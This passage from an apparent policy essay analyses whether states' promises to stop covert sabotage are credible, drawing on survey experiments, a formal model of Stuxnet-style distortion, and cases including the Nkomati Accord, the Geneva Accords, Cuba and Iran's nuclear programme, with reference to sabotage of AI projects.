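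Respondents who read the denial were less likely to favour complying with Russia's demand to stop the flow of weapons. The denial had no statistically significant effect on support for an American air strike on a Russian base in Ukraine or for going to war with Russian forces there. Pischedda and Cheon conclude that deniability appears to reduce a coercer's leverage without making escalation less likely.

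The paper reports respondents' willingness to comply and their support for escalation. Neither outcome shows whether respondents believed the attacks would stop if NATO gave in. The point about deceitfulness is one of the paper's reasons for expecting denial to reduce compliance, but the experiment did not test it separately.

Several other things could explain the result. Pischedda and Cheon note that a deniable attack may look low-risk, suggesting that the attacker is unwilling to take larger risks in the open. Compliance would then fall because the threat was weaker (a lower p_d), not because the promise was weaker (a higher p_c). Russia's denial may also have made respondents think an accident was more likely, which would have given them less reason to give in. The demand was probably clear enough, since every respondent had read Putin's warning.

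Bloch and McManus provide some evidence for the explanation based on doubt. In September 2022, they told 954 Americans that ships resembling Iranian naval vessels had sunk two American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. Respondents who read that Iran denied the attack were significantly less certain that Iran was responsible than those who read that Iran admitted it. The same was true in a third experiment, with 492 people, even though witnesses, satellite images, foreign intelligence and news investigations all pointed to Iran. Denial therefore probably created some doubt in the Polish scenario too, where the evidence was weaker.

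The Polish experiment shows that denial can make coercion less effective, but not that distrust of the promise is the reason. A researcher could separate the threat from the promise by adding the two questions about belief from the islands experiment.

### The uses of suspicion

The case for secrecy is much stronger for the threat than for the promise to stop. Brown and Fazal (2021) point out in *#SorryNotSorry* that states accused of cyber operations typically neither confirm nor deny them. They refuse to comment, or issue what Brown and Fazal call "non-denial denials", which sound like denials but aren't quite. Earlier research mostly assumed that a state either claims credit or doesn't, and so missed the advantages of remaining a suspect.

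A state that neither admits nor denies sabotage can make rivals think more highly of its cyber capability and resolve, without the risk of escalation that an admission would bring. Its refusal to deny can also affect how rivals see its allies' capabilities, which may make deterrence more believable.

All of these advantages help the threat. Ambiguity has one clear benefit for the promise. A state that has refused to comment has not lied, so the target has less reason to infer that it would lie about stopping. But suspicion that is useful during a dispute persists after a settlement. A state that has encouraged its rival to blame it for every unexplained failure will have trouble persuading the rival that it did not cause the latest one. If the target also suspects the state's allies, it needs assurances from them too.

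The political scientist Austin Carson described in Good Authority in 2017 how a secret operation can send a message to one government alone. According to *The Washington Post*, the Obama administration responded to Russian interference in the 2016 election partly by planting computer code in sensitive Russian systems where Moscow was bound to find it. Carson compares such signals to a dog whistle that the adversary can hear but the public cannot. He argues that secret threats are credible partly because they take resources and carry risks, including the risk of exposure.

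Carson says that a coercer must set out an action it will take "only if" the target fails to do as it wants. The promise is in the words "only if", but the costs and risks he discusses are evidence only that the coercer might act. The Russian case also involved deterrence, where assurance is easier, because if the Russians found the code and nothing happened, they could see some restraint for themselves.

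### A demand without a name

Blagden argues that anonymity may protect a coercer less than people think. He is writing for governments that want to deter cyberattacks by threatening retaliation but may not know whom to retaliate against. He reasons that an attacker that wants to change someone's behaviour has to reveal what change it wants, which also reveals an interest it values. The victim can threaten that interest without knowing who the attacker is. If an unidentified NATO country launched a cyberattack on Russia, for example, Russia could retaliate against something all the members value, so the guilty country would suffer along with the others.

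Blagden uses this argument to address a problem with the victim's threat to retaliate and does not discuss the attacker's promise to stop. The argument still helps with the terms of that promise, because a target that can work out what its attacker wants has some idea of what would satisfy the attacker, even if nobody has issued a demand. If several states share that interest, meeting it gives all of them less reason to attack, so in a simple case the target might not need to know which one was responsible.

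Few cases are that simple. A laboratory that suffers a string of failures may learn that somebody opposes its project, but not whether they would accept a smaller project or one under inspection. States that agree on stopping the project may also want different things afterward.

Blagden's argument could also help to enforce a bargain. A target could announce that if the sabotage resumed, it would retaliate against the interests the sabotage served, whoever was responsible. A coercer that took this seriously would have a reason to keep its promise and restrain its friends, even if it had admitted nothing. But the target would have to be willing to harm states that had done nothing, and strong enough to carry out the threat. Blagden attributes Iran's failure to deter sabotage of its nuclear programme to military inferiority, not to doubt about whose interests the sabotage served.

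A third state that disliked the bargain could also try to wreck it with a false-flag attack, which makes somebody else look guilty. Blagden suggests that an innocent suspect can clear itself by renouncing whatever the attack seemed designed to gain. That could work for a bystander, but it is little use to a saboteur that has stopped, because it would have to renounce the concession it wanted from the bargain.

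### Sabotage that the target never notices

Vićić and colleagues show how sabotage could help a coercer get its way even if the target never detects it. They drew the idea from Stuxnet, a computer virus that damaged Iranian centrifuges while making the failures look like bad parts or bad engineering. They call this clandestine distortion because it distorts the target's view of its own abilities.

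Vićić and colleagues set out the idea in a formal model. A target is working on a project whose true chance of success is b, and success would be worth V. The target cannot observe b and has to rely on a signal θ, such as its test results. θ equals b without sabotage but falls to b/(1 + γ) with it, where a larger γ means more distortion. They leave out physical damage to isolate the attack's effect on beliefs.

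The coercer may be skilled at hidden attacks and need few resources for them, or unskilled and need many. The target doesn't know which type it faces, and assigns probability p to the unskilled type. The coercer decides whether to attack and whether to threaten sanctions. The target then sees the threat and the signal, and decides whether to give up. If it carries on, it loses S to the sanctions and hopes that the project succeeds. If it gives up, it neither gains nor loses anything.

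Vićić and colleagues concentrate on an equilibrium, a situation in which neither side would do better by changing its behaviour alone. Both types of coercer threaten sanctions, but only the skilled type attacks, because the benefit exceeds its costs and falls short of the unskilled type's. The target knows that its signal may be too low, so it averages the two possibilities and estimates its chance of success as

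pθ + (1 − p)(1 + γ)θ

It gives up if this estimate, multiplied by V, is less than S.

Suppose the target gains 10 from success and loses 3 from sanctions, and an attack halves the signal, so γ is 1. If hidden attacks were impossible, the target would give up whenever its chance of success was below 0.30. The table shows how the possibility of an attack changes this threshold.

| Target's belief that the coercer is skilled | Gives up without an attack if b is below | Gives up under attack if b is below |
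|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Almost 1 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

If a project's true chance of success is 0.35, it is worth 3.5 on average, so a target that knew this would accept sanctions costing 3 and carry on. But if the target thinks the coercer is as likely to be skilled as not, a hidden attack makes it give up the project.

The advantage disappears as the target becomes more suspicious. In the bottom row, an attack only brings the threshold back to 0.30, where it would have been if such attacks did not exist, and the coercer still has to spend resources on the attack. If it stopped, the target would keep correcting for distortion that was no longer there and would persist with projects whose chance of success was as low as 0.15. The coercer therefore has a reason to continue the sabotage even though it gains nothing compared with a world without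 it. It would also be worse off if it paused as a gesture of goodwill before the target had conceded.

The model gives slightly too little weight to the possibility of sabotage. A poor signal is itself a reason to suspect sabotage, but the formula leaves p unchanged after the target sees the signal. If every value of b is equally likely, correcting this lowers the 0.40 in the table to about 0.36, which makes the effect smaller but does not eliminate it.

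In the model, the coercer promises to impose sanctions only if the target refuses, and the target never doubts this promise. The coercer makes no promise about the sabotage, which takes place before the target decides and does not depend on the decision. Vićić and colleagues say that hidden cyber operations are not designed to signal demands, and that open measures such as sanctions must communicate them.

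A small change to the model shows how much it depends on the promise about sanctions. Let p_c be the chance that the target suffers the sanctions even after giving up. It then gives up only if

estimated chance of success × V < (1 − p_c) × S

This is the earlier condition for compliance, with the project's expected value as what the target loses by complying. Hidden sabotage lowers that value by making the project look less worth keeping, but it does not lower p_c. If the target is sure that the sanctions will continue even if it complies, the right-hand side is zero, and even a project with a tiny chance of success is worth keeping.

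A government that blames its own engineers may still abandon a project, which qualifies the idea that undetected sabotage cannot coerce. But it does so because it is also under open pressure and believes that this pressure will then end. The concession may not last, because if the government later discovers the sabotage, it will learn that the project was more promising than it seemed.

Vićić and colleagues' advice on suspicion is also the opposite of Brown and Fazal's. They warn a state against convincing rivals that it has capabilities it lacks, because a suspicious target discounts its own failures and becomes bolder. Both can be right, because Brown and Fazal write about attacks that the victim has noticed. A state will have trouble making its rival fear sabotage while also getting it to mistake sabotage for incompetence.

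### Ending a campaign quietly

Secrecy may strengthen the promise itself when the obstacle to stopping is political. A government that coerces openly has to explain to its public why it is letting a rival off. Sanctions become harder to repeal once they are in place, according to an article in War on the Rocks. A government can end a secret campaign without a vote or a speech, and a public that never knew about the campaign won't call for more.

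Secrecy may also make it easier for the target to give way. Carson argues that the secrecy of Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected Syrian nuclear site gave Damascus a chance to save face and respond cautiously. Syria conceded nothing by holding back, but a government that can avoid retaliating without humiliation might also find it easier to shelve a project. In the formula, this would lower c, the cost of complying.

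Bloch and McManus's experiments give this some support. In the first, Iran's denial lowered Americans' preference for escalation by nearly 14 points on a 100-point scale, and reduced support for an air strike by 22 per cent and for war by 19 per cent. They estimate that about a third of the effect came from doubt about who was responsible, a fifth from less concern about America's reputation, and a tenth from a weaker sense of insult. In the second experiment, with 477 people and Qatar as the attacker, the effect was about 50 per cent larger. In the third, where the evidence against Iran was overwhelming, the effect was less than a quarter of its size in the first and did not meet the standard of significance they had set in advance.

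It is not clear why Bloch and McManus found an effect on escalation and Pischedda and Cheon did not. Bloch and McManus expect denial to matter less when the attacker is militarily strong, because people will be wary of escalating in any case. Russia is much stronger than Iran or Qatar, which may partly explain the difference. If they are right, denial also does less to calm disputes between great powers. Neither team studied the coercer's own public, whose silence would allow a secret campaign to end quietly.

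Leaders can stop an unacknowledged sabotage campaign without anyone at home noticing, but they can also resume it unnoticed. A public that doesn't know about the campaign cannot demand more punishment or object to a broken promise. Secrecy therefore makes a promise to stop more believable if the target thinks the rival's leaders would like to stop but could not defend doing so at home. If the target thinks they would rather continue, secrecy removes one of the few things that might restrain them.

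## Has covert pressure continued after the target gave way?

In March 1984 South Africa signed a treaty promising not to support rebels in Mozambique, but it secretly kept supplying them. Mozambique had already begun making a concession in return. The case is unusually well documented because Mozambican and Zimbabwean troops later captured the rebels' papers. Covert pressure also followed concessions over Afghanistan in 1988 and Cuba in 1962, but neither was a simple case of a state breaking its promise to a target that had trusted it.

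### The Nkomati Accord

Rhodesia formed the Mozambican National Resistance (RENAMO) in 1976, when Mozambique was harbouring insurgents who opposed Rhodesia's white government. South Africa took the group over in 1980. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era abuses in the 1990s, the South African military trained RENAMO's fighters and airdropped supplies to them inside Mozambique every month. One drop in May 1983 took four transport aircraft and included 450 rifles and 800 hand grenades. South African special forces also carried out sabotage, and one officer died near Beira in 1981 when a bomb he meant for a railway line exploded early.

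South Africa wanted Mozambique to stop helping the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement fighting apartheid. *South African Strategy Towards Mozambique Since Nkomati* (Davies, 1987) cites official estimates that by January 1984 the rebels had destroyed 140 villages and 840 schools and done $3.8 billion of damage in all. Mozambique had also suffered a drought and a flood, and was asking its creditors to renegotiate $4.5 billion of debt. On 16 March 1984, Mozambique's president, Samora Machel, and South Africa's prime minister, P. W. Botha, signed the *Agreement on Non-Aggression and Good Neighbourliness*, usually called the Nkomati Accord.

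The accord explicitly counts sabotage as a use of force. Each government promised to close the bases, training centres, arms depots and radio stations of any group planning violence against the other, and not to support such groups through third countries. The text doesn't mention RENAMO or the ANC, or say that either government had helped them. It was a pledge without admission, a promise about future conduct that doesn't address past conduct. South Africa did not publicly acknowledge helping RENAMO until April 1985, when it also claimed to have stopped.

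South Africa made the promise publicly, and sent P. W. Botha's speech at the signing to the United Nations with the *Letter dated 11 April 1984 from the Permanent Representative of South Africa* (United Nations, 1984). The prospect of losing face abroad evidently did not stop it from breaking the promise, but did give it a strong reason not to do so openly.

Mozambique quickly carried out its side of the agreement. Its police searched ANC members' homes within days, and within weeks the government had ordered many members to leave. It let the ANC keep only a diplomatic office with a staff of ten.

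Evidence before the TRC showed that in the two months before South Africa signed the accord, RENAMO received enough weapons to last two years. The CIA's *South African Ties to RENAMO* (1988) also reports a large transfer shortly before the accord. Even if South Africa had fully complied from the day it signed, the rebels could have kept fighting until about 1986.

### What changed after the signing

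South Africa mostly gave up the parts of the campaign that outsiders could see. Craig Williamson, a former South African spy, told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission that an official project had become a covert one. According to Davies, South African raids on houses near Maputo, the Mozambican capital, stopped, and RENAMO's radio station went off the air, except for a period when it broadcast from a South African "homeland". Officers who had taken part in combat became background advisers, and front companies took over more of the supply.

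Davies, who relied heavily on the captured papers, concludes that the military did almost nothing to limit its support. The CIA judged in 1988 that the aid was much smaller than before the accord, though it admitted that it lacked detailed and reliable reports. Both may be right about different years, and an army that had delivered two years' weapons in advance would have had less to send. Either way, Mozambique got little relief. By September 1984 the rebels were active in all ten provinces, including Maputo province, where they had barely operated before the accord.

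Targets of open coercion often fear that giving way will bring further demands, as it did for Mozambique. In October 1984 South Africa hosted talks between Machel's government and the RENAMO rebels, and pressed for a coalition with RENAMO as the junior partner. Neither side accepted. The following spring South Africa proposed joint paramilitary forces to guard Mozambique's power lines and its railway to Maputo, both of which were rebel targets. At the end of April saboteurs hit a bridge on the railway line from South Africa. Sources in Maputo told Davies that they took the attack as a demonstration of why Mozambique needed the joint forces, but Mozambique still refused them.

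### From denial to admission

The accord had set up a Joint Security Commission of senior officials from both countries to consider alleged violations. It had no outside members, so South African officials helped to judge complaints against South Africa. Faced with evidence that supplies were still crossing the border, they argued that their government had forbidden the shipments and that others were sending them illegally. Portuguese businessmen living in South Africa and disobedient intelligence officers were rumoured to be responsible.

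This explanation gave Mozambique a reason to be patient. When its leaders began complaining in public in late 1984, they accused only "certain forces and individuals" in South Africa. They accused the government itself some months later.

Pik Botha, the South African foreign minister, denied on 31 January 1985 that his country supported RENAMO (South African History Online, *South African Foreign Minister, 'Pik' Botha denies South African support for RENAMO*) and said it was committed to the accord. Some gestures of good faith followed. In March South Africa announced the arrest of a gang of forgers with links to the rebels, restricted flights near the border and moved troops there. Hours before the announcement, saboteurs had cut power lines to Maputo two kilometres from South African territory. In April the deputy foreign minister, Louis Nel, said South Africa's priority was to help get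 rid of RENAMO.

On 28 August 1985 Zimbabwean and Mozambican troops overran RENAMO's headquarters at Gorongosa, in central Mozambique. They found a diary and notebook in which the RENAMO leader's secretary had recorded South African deliveries of arms, medicine and communications equipment up to the middle of that year. South African officers had told the rebels to save ammunition by avoiding the Mozambican army and attacking economic targets. The entries mentioned meetings with or messages from several of South Africa's most senior generals.

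They also showed that Nel had visited the base in secret, though accounts differ about when. NZPA-AP's *S.A. admits breaking Mozambique treaty* (1985), a news agency report, puts three visits between June and October 1984, while Davies puts the first shortly after Nel's statement of April 1985, in which he promised to help eliminate the rebels.

Machel summoned Pik Botha to Maputo in mid-September and confronted him with the diary. Two days later, on the eve of Machel's meeting with President Reagan in Washington, Botha admitted that South Africa had violated the accord. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Admits It Broke Treaty* suggests that Botha expected Machel to show Reagan the evidence. The violations Botha listed included regular supplies of weapons, landing strips and at least one trip by submarine for rebel leaders. He called them "technical violations" and said they were meant to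 bring the rebels to negotiations.

Mozambique History Net's *Mozambique Publishes Extracts from the «Gorongosa Documents»* records a further denial in October, when General Constand Viljoen, the head of the armed forces, claimed that Soviet experts had cleverly falsified the documents. Pik Botha later told the TRC that they were genuine.

### Deceit or loss of control?

South Africa's leaders may have signed the accord intending to break it, or their army may have broken it without their knowledge. The difference matters to a target because a lying government needs a stronger reason to keep its word, while an honest one that can't control its soldiers needs help controlling them or has to include them in the agreement.

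The TRC leaned towards loss of control as the explanation. It found that the cabinet, the State Security Council (which coordinated security policy) and P. W. Botha himself appeared not to have known of the continuing aid. It thought Viljoen may have authorised it. The captured papers give some support to the loss-of-control explanation. Officers had called Pik Botha a traitor and bugged his conversations with the Mozambicans, and nobody told him about his deputy's visits to Gorongosa.

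But the commission had little evidence on the crucial point. It had no military file on RENAMO for 1984, the year of the accord. Most of what it knew about the project came from Roland Hunter, an aide in the responsible section who had passed information to the ANC in the early 1980s and gone to prison for it. The commission was probably right to qualify its findings with "appears" and "may have".

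Davies thought it much more likely that the State Security Council had decided to break the accord, with P. W. Botha's complicity. He noted that several of the officers named in the diary sat on the council or were close to it. Two of them were promoted on 1 November 1985, a month after Mozambique published the documents, one to chief of the defence force and the other to chief of the army. P. W. Botha also declared his full confidence in Viljoen. Davies openly opposed the South African government, and he conceded that he had no hard information about why it would sign a treaty it meant to break.

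He did suggest a motive. RENAMO's attacks had pushed Mozambique to negotiate, and South Africa still wanted more, including a share of power for the rebels. Even the officials who favoured diplomacy wanted political concessions before disbanding RENAMO's camps. On this account, ministers and generals disagreed about how much force to use, but none wanted to give it up.

The weapons delivered before the signing are the strongest evidence of deceit, because whoever sent two years' supplies in two months must have expected the war to continue. That makes it hard to blame a few junior officers who were slow to obey. The deliveries don't show that P. W. Botha knew at the time, but he seems to have tolerated the breach after it became public in September 1985. He could no longer plead ignorance, yet he kept the generals, and in May 1988 the CIA was still describing South African communications,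 intelligence and supplies for RENAMO as part of a two-track policy that combined military pressure with economic help.

The CIA also reported that South African security officials had a reason to continue that was unrelated to new demands. They believed that Mozambique had made some effort to restrain the ANC, but they distrusted Joaquim Chissano, Machel's successor, and thought that only "constant pressure" would keep him restraining the group. If a concession requires continued compliance, as giving up a research programme does, the target may therefore go on being hurt as a precaution.

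### What Mozambique did next

In June 1985 Machel met the leaders of Tanzania and Zimbabwe in Harare to discuss military support for Mozambique, and Zimbabwean troops joined the war. After the documents were captured, Mozambique insisted on suspending the Joint Security Commission. South Africa had hoped the accord would win it recognition as the leading power in the region, but it became more isolated instead.

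RENAMO came to depend less on South Africa, its sponsor. By 1987 it had about 20,000 men, twice as many as in 1983, and was capturing most of its arms and ammunition from the Mozambican army. The CIA believed that RENAMO could have kept fighting, though less effectively, if South Africa had cut it off completely, so by then even an honest promise from Pretoria could not have ended the war.

Yet Mozambique never formally renounced the accord, and it went on restricting the ANC. It had learned that compliance would not stop the attacks, but it could still expect defiance to make them worse. The CIA expected South Africa to respond to a renunciation with more training, ammunition and perhaps heavier weapons. A target can still have some reason to comply after the other side breaks its promise, though a much weaker one than it was offered.

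### Pakistan and the Geneva Accords

In 1988 the target was the Soviet Union, which had sent troops into Afghanistan in December 1979. The United States and Pakistan armed the Afghan rebels, or mujahideen, and demanded that the troops leave. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, set a timetable for withdrawal in February 1988. In the *Geneva Accords* (1988), signed on 14 April, Pakistan and the Afghan government promised not to interfere in each other's affairs, and the United States and the Soviet Union acted as guarantors. According to the United Nations, which monitored the settlement, 100,300 Soviet troops were to withdraw. Half were to leave within three months and the rest by 15 February 1989.

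Everybody at the negotiations knew that Pakistan would struggle to keep its promise. In December 1987 the American secretary of state, George Shultz, had told Gorbachev that American aid to the rebels would stop 60 days after the withdrawal began. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that Washington later changed its position and insisted on supplying the rebels for as long as Moscow supplied the Afghan government. This was awkward for Pakistan, because the only realistic route for American weapons into Afghanistan ran through its territory.

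On 23 March 1988 Shultz tried to persuade the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, not to accuse Pakistan of a violation if the weapons supplies continued. The U.S. State Department's *Secretary's Fourth Restricted Session with Shevardnadze* (1988) records Shevardnadze's answer that Pakistan "was bound by the accords not to supply the opposition". He accepted that the guarantors had no such obligation, and told Shultz that how the Americans got their weapons in was their own problem. The two sides eventually left arms supplies out of the text.

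At the signing, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported a White House spokesman's public statement that the United States would support the mujahideen as the Soviets supported Kabul. Privately, Reagan's national security adviser, Powell (1988), complained to Shultz that the word "restraint" in the American statement implied some balancing of the two sides' supplies. He wrote that Reagan expected the rebels to get whatever Washington thought they needed unless Moscow cut off Kabul completely.

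Pakistan had signed the non-interference agreement itself, so it couldn't be as frank. According to MERIP's *Pakistan After Reagan* (1988), its president, Zia ul-Haq, had been reluctant to sign and wanted a friendlier government in Kabul first. In a well-known story, usually credited to Shultz, Zia told Reagan how Pakistan would manage the contradiction. Ibrahim's *Muslims Have the Right to Lie in a Good Cause* quotes Zia's reply from a history by the journalist Don Oberdorfer: "We'll just lie about it. That's what we've been doing for eight years."

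The quotation is secondhand, and Ibrahim uses it in a polemic about Islam. Faruqui notes in *A Right to Lie* that the writer Dennis Kux quotes Zia saying much the same about lying in a good cause, apparently about Pakistan's nuclear programme. The exact words and the occasion are therefore less certain than the story suggests. There is much better evidence for the policy, because Shultz and Shevardnadze argued about it at length before the signing.

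For a while, Pakistan came closer to keeping its promise than the story implies. The Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan Reportedly Cuts Flow of U.S. Arms to Afghan Rebels* cites Reagan administration sources who said that little more than small arms and ammunition had crossed the border since mid-June 1988. Soviet officials had complained about violations and threatened to slow the withdrawal. Only 23,000 of their troops had left by late June, and Washington did not regard the pullout as irreversible until half had gone. Because the Soviet Union was conceding in stages, it still had something to withhold. Mozambique had expelled most of the ANC within weeks, so it had much less to bargain with when the attacks continued.

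The relief was limited because, according to an American official, the guerrillas were already "flush" with weapons. As in Mozambique, earlier deliveries meant that the sponsor gave up less by stopping new ones. The Soviet Union paused its withdrawal in the autumn but finished on time, and after that it had no troops left whose departure it could delay. A year later the Afghan government told the United Nations that foreign intervention had intensified, and said it had reported about 8,420 serious violations by Pakistan. The government had strong reasons to exaggerate, but nobody disputes that the rebels remained well armed. The Soviet Union kept supplying the government, and the civil war continued until President Najibullah's government fell in 1992, as Kurlander recounts.

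The Geneva Accords are poor evidence that an empty promise can win a concession. The Soviet leadership had decided in principle to leave Afghanistan in October 1985, so by 1988 complying was probably a small concession and may have been a relief. Leaving also ended the harm to Soviet soldiers whether or not Pakistan kept its promise, and the Afghan government bore the consequences when Pakistan broke it.

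### Cuba after the missiles

Cuba had been in a similar position a generation earlier. In October 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove his nuclear missiles from the island, and President Kennedy offered assurances against an invasion if the United Nations could verify the removal. Kennedy did not mention sabotage in the offer, although the Central Intelligence Agency had been running a covert campaign against Cuba, Operation Mongoose, for most of the year. Fidel Castro, whom Khrushchev had not consulted, demanded an end to sabotage and exile raids, and refused to admit inspectors.

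On 19 June 1963, months after the Soviet missiles had left Cuba, Kennedy approved a new programme of sabotage against Cuban power supplies, oil, transport and factories. President Johnson halted the CIA's raids in April 1964, when Castro was still in power and allied to Moscow.

Kennedy had never promised to stop sabotage, so he did not break a promise. The sabotage harmed Cuba, but the concession had come from Moscow, and in Washington's view Castro had conceded nothing. The case does show, however, how a bargain can leave out covert pressure. Everyone would see an invasion, but a government can keep a promise not to invade while its agents secretly blow up a refinery.

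### How far support for rebels resembles sabotage

Of the three cases, only Cuba's involved mainly sabotage by a state's own agents and recruits. In the other two, states armed rebel movements. In all three, the sponsors wanted to hurt the target while denying or playing down their part in it. Much of the damage was also the same. RENAMO cut power lines and railways, and the Nkomati Accord treated both sabotage and support for armed bands as breaches.

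Rebels differ from saboteurs mainly because they have their own aims. RENAMO's leaders accused South Africa of betrayal when it would not back all their political demands, and the mujahideen rejected the Geneva Accords outright. Either movement could therefore undermine a settlement. A state whose own officers carry out the sabotage, as in the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, should find it easier to stop. To that extent, the cases of Mozambique and Afghanistan exaggerate how hard it would be for a saboteur to keep a covert promise.

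On the other hand, a broken promise is easier to prove when it involves support for rebels. They need aircraft, depots and thousands of recruits, and they occupy bases that an army can overrun. Mozambique had suspected South Africa for more than a year before it captured the diary. It might never have found such proof against a handful of saboteurs with no headquarters, so a broken promise to end sabotage could stay deniable for much longer.

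South Africa's tactic of stockpiling weapons for RENAMO before the signing probably applies best to AI projects. A saboteur could gain access to a rival's systems before promising to stop, and leave that access in place. It could then claim to have stopped its operations while still being able to resume them quickly.

### Why broken promises are easier to find

Mozambique captured and published documents because the war had continued. If South Africa had kept its word, Zimbabwean troops might never have attacked Gorongosa, and nobody would have had much reason to ask who had supplied a fading rebellion. When a secret campaign ends as promised, neither side has a reason to disclose it. Historians therefore find broken promises more easily than kept ones, though a few states are known to have kept such promises for a time.

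Historians can badly misjudge how often states keep secret promises to stop covert pressure if broken promises are more likely to come to light. Suppose states make 100 such promises and break 20. If 60 per cent of the broken promises and 10 per cent of the kept ones come to light, historians will know of 12 broken promises and 8 kept ones. They would conclude that most such promises are broken, when four out of five are kept. They can't correct the count because nobody knows the real rates of discovery.

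Other biases work in the opposite direction. Pauly argues that targets of open coercion refuse the bargains they trust least. The same applies to secret coercion, so the least reliable promises may never be tested. Some broken promises also escape detection. The United Nations had only 50 military officers to watch Afghanistan and Pakistan, and rough terrain, late reports and danger hampered their investigations. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.N. Observers Aren't Doing Afghan Duty* quotes a State Department spokesman as saying that the observers had looked into some charges but "have not documented any violations". The United States had said at the signing that it would keep arming the rebels.

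A handful of exposed cases can't show how often states break promises to end covert pressure. A government weighing a secret promise today can read about Nkomati, but it has no comparable record of the campaigns that stopped. The exposed cases are better evidence of how a state can break such a promise, and of what its rival is likely to fear.

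## Did the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme leave Iran a way to make it stop?

The sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme is the closest precedent for the sabotage of an AI project, because states used their own agents and programmers to attack a technical project. South Africa and Pakistan hurt their targets through rebel armies, which had aims of their own. The states that attacked Iran's programme wanted to slow or stop the enrichment of uranium, which can fuel a power station at low purity and a bomb at about 90 per cent. They sabotaged the programme for about two decades, and then began to bomb it openly.

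Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. The agreement set out how Iran could get economic sanctions lifted, but it contained no promise to end sabotage. The known attacks had stopped anyway, and they did not resume until 2020. By then the United States had left the agreement and Iran was exceeding the limits.

### Was Iran complying when the attacks came?

A state that sabotages another for defying a demand is carrying out a threat, but if it does so after the other has complied, it breaks a promise. During negotiations, the saboteur may be trying to get a better deal or to prevent one.

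Iran made its first large concession in October 2003, a few months after the invasion of Iraq, when it suspended enrichment and agreed to stricter inspections. Pauly adds that Iran secretly halted its main effort to build a bomb but continued some of the research covertly. The suspension broke down in 2005, and by January 2006 Iran was enriching uranium again.

David Sanger's January 2016 New York Times article *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes. Left Unspoken on Iran?* reports that American sabotage began under President Clinton. The CIA recruited insiders in the nuclear black market to supply Iran with faulty goods. In 2006, power supplies that the United States had tampered with blew up at Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran was defying its coercers by then, but the tampering came earlier, possibly while Iran was still observing its suspension.

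Stuxnet began damaging centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, in late 2009. It destroyed roughly 1,000 of them and probably delayed the programme by about a year. Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed several nuclear scientists, mostly with bombs attached to their cars. Throughout this period, Iran defied United Nations resolutions and occasionally took part in talks.

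| Date | Pressure on Iran | Acknowledged? | What Iran was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Tampered power supplies explode | No | Defying demands to stop enrichment |
| From late 2009 | Stuxnet damages centrifuges | No | Defying, with occasional talks |
| 2010 to January 2012 | Killings of scientists | No | Defying, with occasional talks |
| November 2013 to May 2018 | No widely reported sabotage or killings | – | Bargaining, then complying |
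| May 2018 | United States leaves the agreement and restores sanctions | Yes | Complying |
| July and November 2020 | Explosion at Natanz; killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | No | Exceeding the limits |
| April 2021 | Second explosion at Natanz | No | Exceeding the limits while bargaining |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bomb nuclear sites | Yes | Exceeding the limits while bargaining |
| February 2026 | Israel and the United States attack again | Yes | Bargaining, with inspectors shut out of bombed sites |

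Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, a year after the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal, so Iranian officials could fairly say that the United States broke the deal first.

No well-known act of sabotage took place while Iran was observing the 2013 or 2015 agreements. The closest was a theft on 31 January 2018, when Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took about 55,000 pages of files on Iran's past weapons research. They damaged no equipment, but in April the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, used the files to demand an end to the 2015 agreement. President Trump, who had already wanted to leave it, withdrew the United States in May.

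### Why the killings stopped

The best account of the pause in the killings is Dan Raviv's March 2014 report for CBS News, *U.S. pushing Israel to stop assassinating Iranian nuclear scientists*. Sources close to Israel's intelligence agencies told Raviv, who co-wrote a history of Israeli intelligence, that the agencies had felt pressure from the Obama administration to stop. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had also concluded that the campaign was too dangerous for its best agents, whom Iran might capture and hang. By then, Netanyahu had ordered Mossad to look for evidence that Iran was cheating on the November 2013 interim agreement.

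The sources were anonymous, and Israel has never acknowledged the campaign. The pause in the killings can't have been a reward for Iran's concession in the interim agreement, because the last killing in the series came in January 2012, 22 months before that agreement. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, publicly condemned the killings without naming Israel. Secret talks between the United States and Iran began that summer, and the pause may have made them easier.

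An Iranian official who read about the pause in the killings would have wanted to know whether American pressure or the danger to agents had caused it. If pressure had stopped the killings, they might not resume while Washington cared about the talks, but if the danger had stopped them, they might resume as soon as Mossad found a safer method. Fakhrizadeh, who had directed Iran's weapons project before 2003, was killed in November 2020, reportedly by a remote-controlled machine gun that put no gunman at risk.

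Mossad's new assignment was also only partly reassuring, because agents who look for cheating need much the same access as saboteurs. A network left in place makes it quicker to start again, as did the weapons that South Africa delivered to RENAMO before signing the Nkomati Accord.

### The promise that Washington did make

Pauly argues that Iran made concessions in 2015 because the sanctions hurt and because it could believe they would end. The United States had been adding sanctions since 1979 over terrorism, missiles and human rights as well as nuclear weapons. Iran feared that Washington would lift a nuclear sanction and then impose the same one under another label. The negotiators separated the nuclear sanctions from the rest and agreed that relabelling one this way would breach the deal.

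Some punishments were hard to classify as nuclear or non-nuclear. The United States had sanctioned Iran's central bank over money laundering, but Gary Samore, who coordinated White House policy on weapons of mass destruction, told Pauly that "of course it was aimed at the nuclear issue". Under a compromise, the bank kept its money-laundering designation but regained its foreign assets and its access to SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. Iran also wanted annexes listing exactly who would get relief. Just before Iran agreed to the deal, the negotiators settled the last issue, the wording of a new Security Council resolution that would lift the nuclear sanctions but keep the restrictions on missiles.

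Congress was the main spoiler inside the United States. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that a future president could undo the agreement "with the stroke of a pen". The White House negotiated a law under which only a two-thirds majority in both houses could block the deal, and Congress passed it two months before the deal was final. The law kept Congress from blocking the deal, but the next president withdrew from it, as the senators had warned he could.

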